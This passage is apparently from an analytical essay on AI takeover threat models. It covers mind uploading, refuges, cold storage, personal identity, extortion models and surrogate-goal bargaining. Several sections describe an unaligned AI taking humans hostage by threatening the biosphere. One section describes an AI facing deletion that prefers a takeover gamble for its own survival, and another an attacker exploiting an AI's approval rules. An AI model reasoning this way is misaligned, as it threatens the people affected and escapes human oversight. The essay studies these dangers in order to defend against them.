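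A refuge could filter its incoming air and keep its air pressure slightly above that outside, so that most leaks flowed outwards. Heat and bleach should kill mirror bacteria as they kill ordinary ones, so the occupants could sterilise supplies. But these precautions would have to protect both the people and their crops every day for decades. Buterin says his arguments about biological attack don't cover mirror life. He doubts it could give an AI a sudden, complete victory, but a slow one could be just as deadly for people outside the refuge.

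A refuge for a few people could still prevent extinction. Robin Hanson argued in 2007 that a permanent refuge for as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances of surviving some global disasters. With Lunar Palace's crop area per person, a refuge of that size would need about 3,000 square metres of crops. Mars is a much worse place for one than Earth. Zach Weinersmith, also in 80,000 Hours' collection, argues that settling space won't help with threats to civilisation any time soon unless AI becomes extraordinarily capable.

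### Cold storage

Christiano's last resort, storing people until AI can revive them, would remove their need for oxygen, water and food. Stored people would also need much less space. Eight billion brains, without containers, would fit in a cube about 220 metres on each side.

Preserving a brain's structure is much easier than reviving a person. Technicians can fix the structure with chemicals and then cool it. In 2018, a team won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a whole pig brain so well that the connections between its neurons were visible under an electron microscope. Nobody has revived a brain preserved this way. The best results with living tissue involve smaller organs. In 2023, researchers in Minnesota reported storing rat kidneys at about −150°C for up to 100 days, then warming and transplanting them successfully. Tardigrade proteins may also help, since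 *Expression of tardigrade intrinsically disordered proteins in C. elegans* notes earlier work in which Dsup improved the recovery of mammalian cells after thawing.

In surveys by the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, neuroscientists gave a median 40% probability that a well-preserved brain would retain its memories, and doctors gave a median 25% chance of eventual revival, according to the Cryonics Society. Multiplying the two would be a mistake, because the doctors may already have allowed for lost memories. Both figures are informed guesses about something nobody has done, and they assume good preservation, which a patient in an emergency may not get.

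A 25% chance is attractive to someone who is about to die anyway, but a poor offer to a healthy person, who would have to give up an ordinary life before an attack that might never come. Waiting for the attack could be too late, since a disease that killed billions in a few weeks would also kill the technicians. Only a few hundred people are in cold storage today, while about 170,000 die every day.

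The stored people would also depend on machines. Many facilities use liquid nitrogen, which slowly boils away, and the tanks would start to warm within months if nobody refilled them. Refilling them takes far less power than running an upload, and robots could do it, but someone would have to keep wanting it done for as long as the people were in storage.

The chemicals that preserve a brain's structure also lock its proteins together, so warming the brain would not restart it. An AI might one day repair the damage molecule by molecule, but scanning the brain and running a copy would probably be easier. In that case, people who chose storage to stay biological would wake up as uploads.

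## Who would remain biological, and does an uploaded person count as a survivor?

Uploading would protect people from the loss of the biosphere only if an uploaded person counts as a survivor. Anna's cold storage raises the same doubt. If reviving her meant scanning her brain and running a copy, the storage saved her only if the copy is Anna. Moving eight billion people onto computers would be an evacuation if uploads are survivors. Otherwise it would end humanity and leave a digital population with humanity's memories.

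Of the three roles on the aligned side, only that of the protected people depends on whether an uploaded person counts as a survivor. An upload with no feelings could still run a power station, and a mere copy of Anna could still report what Anna wanted.

### Three ways to upload someone in danger

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three main methods, which would do very different things for a person facing a plague or a famine.

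In destructive uploading, technicians destroy the brain as they scan it, as they do in brain mapping today. If Anna is uploaded this way, she no longer has a biological brain that a plague could harm. This protects her only if the upload is Anna, because otherwise the procedure has killed her.

Non-destructive uploading would need a scanner that could record every neuron from outside the skull, and Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon. It would leave two people, a biological original and a digital copy, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. The original would still need to eat and breathe, and a plague a week later would kill that person just as it would have without the scan. The scan would add a digital person without protecting the biological one. If the scan were stored and started only after the original died, the upload would also have no memory of that last week.

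Gradual uploading would replace the brain piece by piece. A tiny robot, which nobody has yet built, would attach itself to a neuron, learn to imitate it, take over its job and move on to the next. Until the process was nearly complete, the person would still have living brain tissue that needs oxygen and sugar. In one of Chalmers's examples it takes 100 months, though he argues that hours or even minutes might work as well. He considers gradual uploading the safest method and is reasonably confident that people would survive it, but he would hesitate before having his brain destroyed and copied.

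### Would an upload be conscious?

If the upload had no experiences, Anna would not have survived in any sense she cared about. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of, so a good enough emulation would be conscious. Chalmers defends this view by imagining that Anna's neurons are gradually replaced with parts that do exactly what the neurons did, so her behaviour never changes and she keeps saying that she is conscious. Her experience must stop suddenly, fade or continue.

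If her experience stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have ended all of it. If her experience faded, she might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe, so he concludes that her experience would probably continue throughout the replacement.

The main reply is that Anna's words can't count as evidence here, because the example is set up so that she says the same things whatever happens to her experience. People can also be badly wrong about their own minds. Patients with Anton syndrome, a rare effect of brain damage, are blind but insist that they can see. Their mistake soon becomes clear when they walk into furniture, but nothing in Anna's behavior would reveal hers.

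Other theorists think that only living things can be conscious. They note that every system people confidently regard as conscious is alive, and that simulating something does not usually produce it. Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated calculator does add, so the argument depends on whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like arithmetic. Chalmers also observes that nobody knows how neurons produce experience, which makes it hard to say why silicon could not.

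A third position requires a particular physical structure, but not necessarily a living one. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, ties consciousness to the way a system's physical parts constrain one another. Tononi and Christof Koch have argued that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, even while running a perfect simulation of a brain. Critics reply that the theory also implies a large enough grid of simple logic gates could be more conscious than a person. If Tononi is right, racks of H100 chips would not work, and uploads might need neuromorphic computers, whose circuits are laid out more like a brain. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) notes that some supporters of uploading already expect this.

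In a 2020 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers, functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, but only a third chose it. No instrument can settle the question by detecting consciousness. Scientific American treats the chance that uploads would feel nothing as a reason not to upload, and this reason gets stronger as more people upload. If functionalism is false, one person who uploads loses their own life, but if everyone uploaded, nobody would be left to experience anything, even though the uploads would still report that all was well.

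### Would the upload be Anna?

Anna's identical twin could be conscious, and even think exactly as she does, without being Anna. So evidence that an upload is conscious isn't enough to show that anyone has survived as that upload.

On the **psychological continuity** view, a person survives if someone later has the right kind of connection to their memories, character and intentions. The best argument for this view is based on gradual replacement. Suppose doctors replace 1% of Anna's brain with digital parts each month. It is hard to believe that the first step kills her, or the second, and after 100 steps her brain is entirely digital. If she survives that, she should also survive when the steps take seconds, and it is then hard to see why replacing her whole brain at once would kill her.

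The main reply uses the case of a non-destructive copy. BioAnna and DigiAnna both remember Anna's childhood, but they are two people, so they can't both be Anna. Most people would say that Anna is BioAnna, who walked out of the clinic. If DigiAnna isn't Anna while BioAnna is alive, killing BioAnna seems unlikely to turn DigiAnna into Anna.

Some philosophers answer that a person survives as the later being that most closely continues them, so the upload is Anna only if the original is gone. This makes her survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Derek Parfit suggested instead that identity isn't what matters. If Anna divides in two, she is identical to neither successor, but her relation to each of them is the kind that makes survival worth wanting. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best answer.

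On the **biological continuity** view, a person survives only if their living brain or body does. The copying case supports this view, and so does the fact that Anna was once a newborn baby, although she shares no memories or plans with that baby. She and the baby are connected by being the same living organism. But supporters have to say when she dies during gradual replacement. If losing one particular neuron can kill her, people may be dying all the time without noticing, since neurons die every day.

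Survival might come in degrees, so that Anna could partly survive. On this view, no single neuron's replacement has to be the one that kills her. The view also suits the faulty emulations that engineers would probably make first. An upload with most of Anna's memories but the wrong rules for learning could be partly Anna. But it is unclear what she should expect before a scan. She wants to know whether she will wake up, and "60% survival" doesn't tell her unless it means a 60% chance of waking. Chalmers adds that if gradual replacement slowly kills people, the normal turnover of matter in their brains may do so too.

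Assuming that uploads are conscious, the views give different verdicts on each method:

| View | Destructive scan | Copy that spares the original | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | Rescue | Anna may continue as both, but one is still in danger | Rescue |
| Closest continuation | Rescue | Anna is the one still in danger | Rescue |
| Biological continuity | Death, then a replacement | Anna is the one still in danger | Death at some point |
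| Survival by degrees | Partial rescue, depending on the copy | Partial survival as the copy; the original is still in danger | Rescue, or a slow partial loss |

In a 2020 survey of about 1,000 professional philosophers, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation is death, while 27% favoured survival. They were more evenly split over a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds an exact copy from new matter. McKenzie and colleagues quote 40% for death and 35% for survival. Some philosophers may therefore object to running a mind on a computer as well as to copying it.

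People who work on brain preservation are much more hopeful. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 of them whether the best possible emulation of themselves would be a genuine revival, and sixteen at least leaned towards yes. This was a survey of believers, since the organisers found respondents through a conference and professional networks and most had spent years in the field, but five still leaned towards no.

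Trying uploading would not settle whether the person survives it. One of the 22 pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would be upset to learn what it was. Each would repeat the original's opinion. Chalmers nevertheless expects that most people would come to accept gradual uploading once their friends had done it and seemed unchanged. He is probably right that people would accept it, but they would do so whether or not their friends had survived.

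### Who would agree to it?

People like the idea of not dying much more than the proposed ways of avoiding death. In *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a set of informal online polls of Americans that began in 2025, 66% said they would choose to live forever "in perfect health and youth". Only 27% favoured preservation after death, even with a promise of revival a few decades later, and 46% opposed it.

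The most direct evidence on uploading comes from *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024), in which 128 people watched clips from a television series and a video game about uploaded characters, then said whether they would upload if their physical body was dying. Thirty-eight per cent said yes. In an earlier survey of 82 people, just over a quarter said yes and almost twice as many said no. The later group had spent over an hour with the story, but there was no control group, so it is hard to know how much the clips changed their minds. Only 28% would accept surviving as a copy, which is all destructive scanning offers if the pessimists are right.

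Thornton and colleagues also asked which benefits of uploading appealed most. Being there for loved ones came first, with 165 points, while the chance of helping humanity survive came eighth, with 48. People may therefore decide as families, and a grandmother who refuses to upload could keep several relatives on Earth. The greatest fear was mental abuse or torture. That fear is worse for people who believe the upload would really be them, since they would be the ones suffering.

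Polls about brain chips have much larger samples, although a chip is a far smaller step than giving up the brain. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, 78% of American adults said they would not want an implant to help them process information better, and 20% said they would. Wording matters a great deal, since 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people to move. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a YouGov poll across 17 countries and territories in which 20% of respondents would consider a chip (25% of men and 15% of women). Milder enhancements get more support. Most of the uses described in *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026) received more than 40% approval from 1,001 residents of Dubai, but these involved operating artificial bodies, which people can stop doing at any time.

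Highly religious people are more likely to object to enhancement. In Pew Research Center's *Highly religious Americans more skeptical of human enhancements such as brain implants* (2022), which analysed answers from 5,107 adults, 81% of the most religious said that widespread brain chips would be "meddling with nature" and cross a line, compared with 50% of the least religious. Better technology would not satisfy some of Thornton's participants, who objected to any extension of life because they believed that God had a plan for them or that death gives life its value.

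Attitudes to uploading are also linked to disgust. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies in which 952 participants read about a scientist moving his mind into a machine. In the basic version, tiny machines replace his neurons one by one, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside a computer. People who cared about purity or were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned him more, while science fiction fans approved. Participants who were anxious about death were also more accepting, as were those who condemned suicide, which suggests that the latter did not see uploading as suicide. These patterns held whether or not the scientist's body died, a detail that philosophers treat as crucial to whether he survives.

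The volunteers would not be a random sample of humanity. Neuroscience News' *Machiavellianism Predicts Approval of Mind Upload Technology* describes a study of 1,007 English-speaking adults in which people with manipulative personalities viewed uploading more favourably. Letting people volunteer might not prevent the surplus of atheists that worried Wei Dai, since atheists were the only religious group in Pew Research Center's analysis that clearly leaned towards all three enhancements it covered.

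### Scanning a million people a day

If everyone agreed to be scanned and clinics could scan a million people a day, scanning the roughly 8.2 billion people alive would take about 8,200 days, or a little over 22 years. That rate is very generous, since a single scan might occupy thousands of microscopes for a year.

Meanwhile, about 360,000 babies arrive each day and about 170,000 people die, so the population grows by roughly 190,000. If those numbers stayed fixed, the clinics would reduce the biological population by only 810,000 a day and would need nearly 28 years. In practice, births and deaths would both fall as fewer biological people remained. If they fell in proportion, the time needed would be

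T = (N/g) × ln[S/(S − g)]

where N is the starting population, g is its present daily growth, S is the number of scans a day and ln is the natural logarithm. With N = 8.2 billion, g = 190,000 and S = 1 million, T is about 9,100 days, or 25 years. The clinics would scan 9.1 billion people, including many of the 1.7 billion born along the way. About 800 million people would die before their turn, unless the clinics gave priority to those who were old or ill. A programme that scanned fewer than 190,000 people a day would never catch up at today's rate of growth.

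An attack could come at any time in those 25 years. After ten years at this rate, more than half of humanity would still be biological.

If some people refused, the queue would be shorter, but more people would remain on Earth at the end of it. If one person in ten refused, 820 million would remain, more than the population of Europe. If only 38% accepted, as in Thornton's small study, about five billion would remain. These people would keep having children, so the biological population might never disappear.

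### Consent, children and money

Adults could choose uploading for themselves, but they would need to understand what they were choosing, and experts can't tell them whether they would survive. They also couldn't change their minds after a destructive scan. Reversibility matters to people even when the technology is a brain chip. In Pew Research Center's survey, 59% said that widespread chips would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off.

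The law is also an obstacle. McKenzie and colleagues know of no country where technicians may begin preserving a person's brain before legal death. A mass evacuation would mean scanning healthy people, which would generally count as killing them under current law. Governments could change the law, but they would first have to take a position on whether a person survives being uploaded.

Choices made under threat are not entirely free either. Even with no attack in prospect, 60% of Americans expected that most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became widespread. If harvests were failing and uploading were the only way to be safe, a person who believed that uploading was death would expect to die whether or not they uploaded.

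Roughly two billion people are under 15. In many countries, judges can order a blood transfusion for a child whose parents refuse it on religious grounds, because the child will clearly live with it and may die without it. It is not clear that a child would survive uploading, so overriding parents who refuse it would be much harder to justify. It is also unclear whether parents should be allowed to consent to it for their children. Waiting until children turned 18 would let them choose for themselves, but it would leave them exposed in biological bodies for years and probably keep their parents on Earth too.

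Copying a child would raise further problems. A child's brain is still growing, and an emulation that got growth wrong might never let a six-year-old mature. If the original survived the scan, two children would want the same mother.

The rich would upload first, at least while an upload cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year to run. They may also be more willing. Futurism reported a survey by a consultancy and a venture capital firm in which 41% of the wealthiest Americans said they would download their minds into a computer, against 19% of those on lower incomes. This is weak evidence, because the article gives no sample size and investors have a reason to look for rich customers. But it fits a common fear, since 57% of respondents in Pew Research Center's survey thought that brain chips would widen the gap between rich and poor.

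People who remained biological would probably be poorer and more religious than those who uploaded, and they might lose much of their influence. In the future Robin Hanson imagines in *The Age of Em*, some biological humans live on income from investments in the uploads' companies and the rest die out. Scientific American calls even this too optimistic, because fast-thinking uploads could find a way to take the investors' income.

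### What about everything else that lives here?

Even if every human uploaded willingly and survived, animals and plants would still be on Earth. Whether this matters depends partly on whether they have value apart from their usefulness to people. In 2020, 51% of the philosophers who considered the question leaned towards an environmental ethics that doesn't centre on humans, and 42% towards one that does.

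The philosopher Richard Routley gave the best-known argument for such value in 1973. He imagined the last man on Earth, who spends his final days destroying every animal and plant he can reach. No human will ever miss them, but most people feel he does something wrong. Mass uploading would make the example less far-fetched, since someone would be the last to upload.

One reply is that the example shows only that the man is vicious. But if nothing of value is at stake, it is hard to say why he is vicious rather than merely odd. Another reply is that animals matter because they can suffer and enjoy things, while forests and species matter only for their effects on animals. Someone who holds this view would still care what happened to billions of birds and mammals after people were gone.

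Uploading the animals would not solve the problem. Scanning every wild animal would take far more work than scanning every person, and no animal could consent. A simulated forest is no substitute for people who value living forests and reefs for their own sake, for much the same reason that Chalmers's simulated rainstorm isn't wet. They would still lose a great deal if someone destroyed the biosphere, even after the last human had left it.

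## Could an attacker still hold the remaining biological humans hostage?

If nine people in ten uploaded, roughly 820 million would still need air and crops. An AI that could take those away could coerce the uploads without threatening them directly. Suppose Anna runs on a computer inside a mountain, while her brother Tom, who refused to upload, farms in the valley. An attacker who can kill Tom can still make demands of Anna, even though a plague can't harm her.

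### Why threats work on people who are safe

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) that to exploit a power to hurt, one has to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him". The adversary also has to understand which behaviour will bring on the violence and which will prevent it. Neither condition depends on whether the adversary is biological or digital. Anna treasures Tom and can understand a threat to hurt him.

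In a passage that the Stimson Center quotes, Schelling distinguishes this power from ordinary strength. Opposing strengths can cancel out, as when two armies block each other's advance, but one side's grief doesn't reduce the other's. Uploading helps with the contest of strength, because digital defenders could keep fighting through a famine, but it does much less to prevent grief. If the attacker kills Tom, Anna can retaliate by wrecking the attacker's factories, but this won't undo his death.

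Victims have reason to doubt most threats because the threatener would also lose something by carrying them out. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) lists four ways to make a threat more believable. Threateners can bind themselves irrevocably, put up something they will forfeit if they back down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational themselves. A human dictator who threatened to poison the world's air might have to seem mad to be believed, but an AI that doesn't need the air would only have to show that it is indifferent to losing it.

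The habitat asymmetry means that carrying out such a threat would harm the attacker less, but threats can work without it. *Credible commitments*, a set of lecture notes on the same theory, rejects the common idea that a threat is credible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades threatening each other with a war that would have ruined both.

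### How much could the attacker demand?

A simple model gives a rough idea. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. Let everything the aligned side values add up to 100 points, and let L be the number of points it would lose with the biosphere. The attacker makes a demand that would cost c points. If the aligned side pays, the attacker leaves the biosphere alone. If it refuses, the attacker destroys the biosphere with probability p. A risk-neutral side, which cares only about the average outcome, compares a certain loss of c with an expected loss of p × L. It would therefore concede at most

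c = p × L

With p at 50%, the limits are:

| Situation | Points lost with the biosphere | Most it would concede |
|---|---|---|
| The aligned side loses everything | 100 | 50 |
| Actors and value source are digital, and biological people make up 30 points | 30 | 15 |
| Half of those people have moved, with value counted per head | 15 | 7.5 |
| Nine in ten have moved, counted the same way | 3 | 1.5 |
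| Nobody is in danger, or the aligned side doesn't care about those who are | 0 | 0 |

The limit in the top row is half of the future, the same share that the threatening 1% demanded in Christiano's example. Making the actors and the value source digital removes most of that. But the limit reaches zero only if the remaining people are completely safe or the aligned side is indifferent to them. If it were indifferent, Anna could not be blackmailed, but nobody would give up anything to save Tom.

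These figures are ceilings, and the attacker might settle for less. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since both sides can do better by agreeing on a price than if the threat is carried out. Preparing a threat also takes resources. An attacker who would put more into a plague than it could collect has no reason to prepare one, so a ceiling of 1.5 might prevent some threats that would be worth making at a ceiling of 50.

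The model assumes that people can weigh lives and resources on one scale, that the attacker makes a single demand and keeps its word, and that p stays the same however many people remain. It also counts every death equally, which is doubtful. Someone who wanted biological humans to continue to exist would mind the deaths of the last thousand far more than the table implies.

The attacker might destroy the biosphere even after the aligned side concedes. If the probability of that is q, the expected loss from conceding is c + qL, and the most the aligned side should concede falls to (p − q) × L. With p at 50%, q at 20% and L at 30 points, that is 9 points instead of 15. If conceding did not reduce the risk, the limit would be zero. The attacker therefore has to convince the aligned side that conceding would make destruction less likely. An unaligned AI might find this harder than making the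 threat believable, because it would still have the plague afterwards and could make another demand.

### Defenders who survive the attack

If the people who run the defences also need the biosphere, an attacker that destroys it kills both its hostages and its opponents. If the defenders and the value source can survive without the biosphere, the attacker would still face an armed opponent after destroying it.

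Digital defenders would have what nuclear strategists call a second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. Britain has kept at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea since 1969, so an enemy who destroyed every British city could still expect retaliation. Each prime minister writes a letter telling the submarines' commanders what to do if the government no longer exists. Whatever held the digital defenders' values would serve the same purpose as that letter. The submarine's crew would have no port to return to, but digital defenders with their own industry could rebuild, and could revive people from cold storage if anyone had learned how. They could also keep deciding what to do with the future, instead of only following instructions written beforehand.

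In the model, the prospect of retaliation lowers p because the attacker would lose more by carrying out the threat. If p fell from 50% to 10% with 30 points at stake, the most the aligned side would concede would fall from 15 points to 3. Moving half of the biological people onto computers would reduce that maximum by less.

The threat of retaliation also has a credibility problem. If Britain were already in ruins, a missile strike would bring nobody back, and a commander might decide against it. Digital defenders would have a more practical reason to fight, because the attacker would still be competing with them for chips and power stations. Killing the hostages would also remove the defenders' main reason for restraint, which fits Schelling's point that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve.

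But deterrence depends on the attacker having something to lose. An AI that owns factories and expects to keep them has a lot to lose, even if its only goal is to make paperclips, while an AI that expects its developers to delete it next month does not. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI facing deletion, if it wanted to preserve itself, would sensibly prefer a small chance of a successful takeover to certain defeat. Threatening to destroy it wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to be destroyed. An AI might also attack despite an adequate deterrent because it overestimates its chances or misunderstands the situation.

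According to Athenarium, a website that comments on Schelling's work, negotiation is fruitless with an opponent who has nothing to lose through conflict. Economic rights could give an AI something to lose. *AI rights for human safety* proposes them so that AI systems would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. A reader of the proposal asked whether sufficiently capable AIs with property rights would soon own all the property. If they did, an unaligned AI would have little need for hostages.

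### Refusing every demand

Anna could also announce that she will never give in. If the attacker believes her, it has nothing to gain by threatening Tom, so it may not threaten him.

Anna will have trouble being believed, because she will want to break her word when the moment comes. *Credible commitments* describes three remedies: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing the future payoffs and manipulating risk. Italy tried the first against kidnappers in 1991, with a law that froze the assets of victims' families so that they could not pay. An AI guardian might keep to a policy of never transferring resources under threat when a frightened parent would not. Its designers could build that policy into its code and let anyone inspect it.

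The attacker can make commitments too. The April 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something. Because each needs a little time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before seeing the other's, and then neither can back down. Making the commitment lapse if the other side has made an incompatible one doesn't clearly help, because an AI might expect its rival to exploit that condition by demanding more. Similarly, a guardian irrevocably committed to refusing demands could face an attacker irrevocably committed to carrying out its threat.

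A policy of refusal may also provoke the violence it aims to prevent. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, points out that refusal makes threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to punish anyone who adopts it, as a warning to others. They would harm whatever the refuser really cares about. Baumann doesn't consider this decisive and allows that firm commitments not to give in might still be valuable.

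Uploading makes a policy of refusal politically harder, because if refusal fails, Tom dies and Anna doesn't. Her safety makes the policy more credible, since she can hold out without risking her life, but it also gives Tom good reason to object to her choosing it for him. Refusal has no effect on an AI that makes no demands and is only trying to take the land.

### Giving the attacker something harmless to threaten

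A surrogate goal is an extra goal, one nobody would otherwise care about, that a target adopts in the hope that attackers will threaten it instead. Baumann's example is an agent that comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill. The agent may still give in, but if it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a harmless sphere.

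In the model, a guardian with a suitable surrogate goal would still concede up to 15 points. The surrogate goal helps when bargaining breaks down, because the attacker then makes the sphere and leaves the biosphere alone.

This works only if the attacker finds the substitute at least as attractive a target. A platinum sphere of that size weighs about 880 kilograms and would cost tens of millions of dollars, so an attacker with a plague already prepared might find the plague cheaper. Costs also change with technology, so Baumann wants a surrogate goal that becomes easier or harder to threaten as the original does. His *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that the attacker may know things about its own costs that the target doesn't. The target can allow for this by making the surrogate easier to threaten, but that also makes the target easier to extort.

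The attacker also has to believe that the agent really has the new goal. People show every day that they care about their children and their farmland, but an agent that is supposed to dread platinum spheres and never tries to prevent them looks as if it is bluffing. Spending its days preventing spheres would make it more convincing but waste a great deal of effort. Digital minds have an advantage here because an attacker might be able to read their goals directly, whereas biological people can hardly change their goals on purpose, let alone prove that they have.

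The biosphere is especially hard to replace with a surrogate goal because so many people care about it. Baumann describes a similar case in which one person's relatives all want that person to live. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, the attacker may still prefer the death threat because it puts pressure on the whole family at once. A threat to the planet puts pressure on everyone, so billions of people and their AI systems would have to coordinate their surrogate goals to compete with it. Baumann sees no obvious way to do this even within a family.

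It seems feasible, at least, to get a language model to take a harmless substitute threat as seriously as a real one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, whose rival, Alice, tells his AI agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob would like his agent to take it just as seriously if Alice threatened to burn the $100 instead, since that would cost her the same and do him no harm.

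The team wrote 101 scenarios of this kind and checked whether models gave in equally often to both sorts of threat. Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on suitable answers worked much better, as did using three separate prompts to detect the harmless threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and answer the translation with no indication of where it came from. The team also tried 1,216 situations in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. In these, the three-prompt method changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1–5%, while training changed it by about 9%.

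So a model can learn to treat a harmless threat as a serious one without becoming obsessed with banknotes. The scenarios did not test whether an attacker would choose the harmless threat, which is what would save Tom. They also let the target only give in or refuse. A guardian under real threat might evacuate people or hand out vaccines, and it is unclear what the equivalent precautions against a platinum sphere would be.

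### Making a failed negotiation less destructive

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is safe if nobody ends up worse off however the parties would have bargained, so they don't need to agree on what would be fair or who would have won. In the notation of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), p is now the pair of plans the two sides would have followed, U(p) is what each side gets from them, and f is a change to the plans. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every possible p and at least one side does strictly better for some p.

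Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. They replace the game with a gentler one:

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
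| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each driver has exactly the same reasons to dare or swerve. But no outcome is worse than it was for either driver, and a collision does far less harm.

The drivers write down their choices and commit in advance to act on the result. If both write "dare", they either crash or both swerve, chosen at random with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash. The other new payoffs use an option the second driver would never normally take, which is to concede completely, giving the first driver 8 points and the second none. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 points.

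The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes a case closer to the hostage problem, in which two AIs negotiate over which values a powerful successor will have. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep those demands but agree that if talks fail, both will try to take over without using the device. In a conflict over the biosphere, the equivalent would be to fight over factories and computers without harming the living planet. The parties could even simulate the war and honour the result.

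An AI indifferent to the biosphere would accept such a deal only if it gained something, such as avoiding retaliation or saving the resources an attack would take. Surviving defenders can therefore give an attacker a reason not to start a conflict, or to accept a safer kind, but only if the attacker has something to lose.

Each side would also need to make commitments that the other could verify. And each would have to be confident that the other wasn't demanding more just because failure would now do less harm, as insured drivers may take less care. The agenda treats this as an open problem, along with how the parties would choose among several possible improvements.

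The agenda also describes a problem for an AI that outlives the people it serves. To keep an AI aligned, developers might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot check with humans. An attacker could exploit this exception by convincing the AI that everyone was dead.

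Even if the details worked, the attacker would keep its bargaining power under such deals. Anna would still give in to the attacker's demands, but Tom would be more likely to survive if she didn't.

### Stopping the attacker instead of copying it

Christiano argues that a large majority can often stop a minority's bad behaviour even when it can't usefully imitate it. If the aligned side had 99% of the world's resources, it could watch the laboratories and data centres where a rogue AI might prepare an attack, and shut the AI down before it made any demands. In the model this lowers p, and if it worked perfectly, Tom would be completely safe.

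Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* that good AIs may fail to stop bad ones. He gives two main reasons. If nobody has learned how to control an AI's motives, there may for a time be no good AIs at all. Even when there are some, an out-of-control AI can do things they won't, such as stealing, lying, manipulating institutions, and causing wars, pandemics, blackouts and famines. It also doesn't have to reconcile many people with different beliefs and goals.

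Having most of the resources may not protect the defenders either. Byrnes notes that Cortés's men were outnumbered 5,000 to one when they landed in Yucatán, and that Stalin would have lost a fight against all other Russians combined. Neither faced a united opponent that understood what was happening. Christiano worries that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which could make the 99% much smaller than it looked.

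Independence from the biosphere would solve only part of the problem. Defenders with fully automated industry could keep fighting through famine and plague, but they would be as vulnerable as ever to theft and deception. They might also find it harder to coordinate, because uploads and biological people would disagree about how much risk to the biological people is acceptable.

Vitalik Buterin is more hopeful. He argues that if the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters in the same time. His more futuristic defences include brain uploading, with a robot for a body. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* helps explain the disagreement. It examines the argument that someone must act first to prevent dangerous AI, and finds that this depends partly on attack being easier than defence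 and on intelligence mattering more than material resources. The argument would fail if these conditions did not hold and no AI were far ahead of the next, but the essay concludes that both conditions probably hold.

Whether attack is easier than defense depends on the target. A server inside a mountain is fairly easy to defend, and a copy elsewhere can take over if it fails, but Tom's valley has no copy. Suppose the aligned side has a 99% chance of stopping each serious attempt on the biosphere, independent of the others. After 50 attempts, there is about a 40% chance that at least one has succeeded. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for the people who remain biological, even if Buterin is right about the machines that protect them.

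A policy of stopping every rogue AI also weakens deterrence, because each one learns that it has nothing to lose. The aligned side could promise to store any AI that surrendered instead of deleting it, and perhaps to run it again once that was safe. This would take few resources. But the AI would have to believe the promise, and the aligned side would have to guard the stored copy against theft.

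## Would digital guardians protect a biosphere they no longer needed?

Anna, who runs on a computer inside a mountain, could survive if her brother Tom's valley died. That makes her harder to defeat but also gives her less to lose. If the people who run governments, armies and companies all became digital, they, like AI, could ruin the biosphere without losing anything they needed. The habitat asymmetry would then exist among humans, between people like Anna and people like Tom.

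### What shared dependence does now

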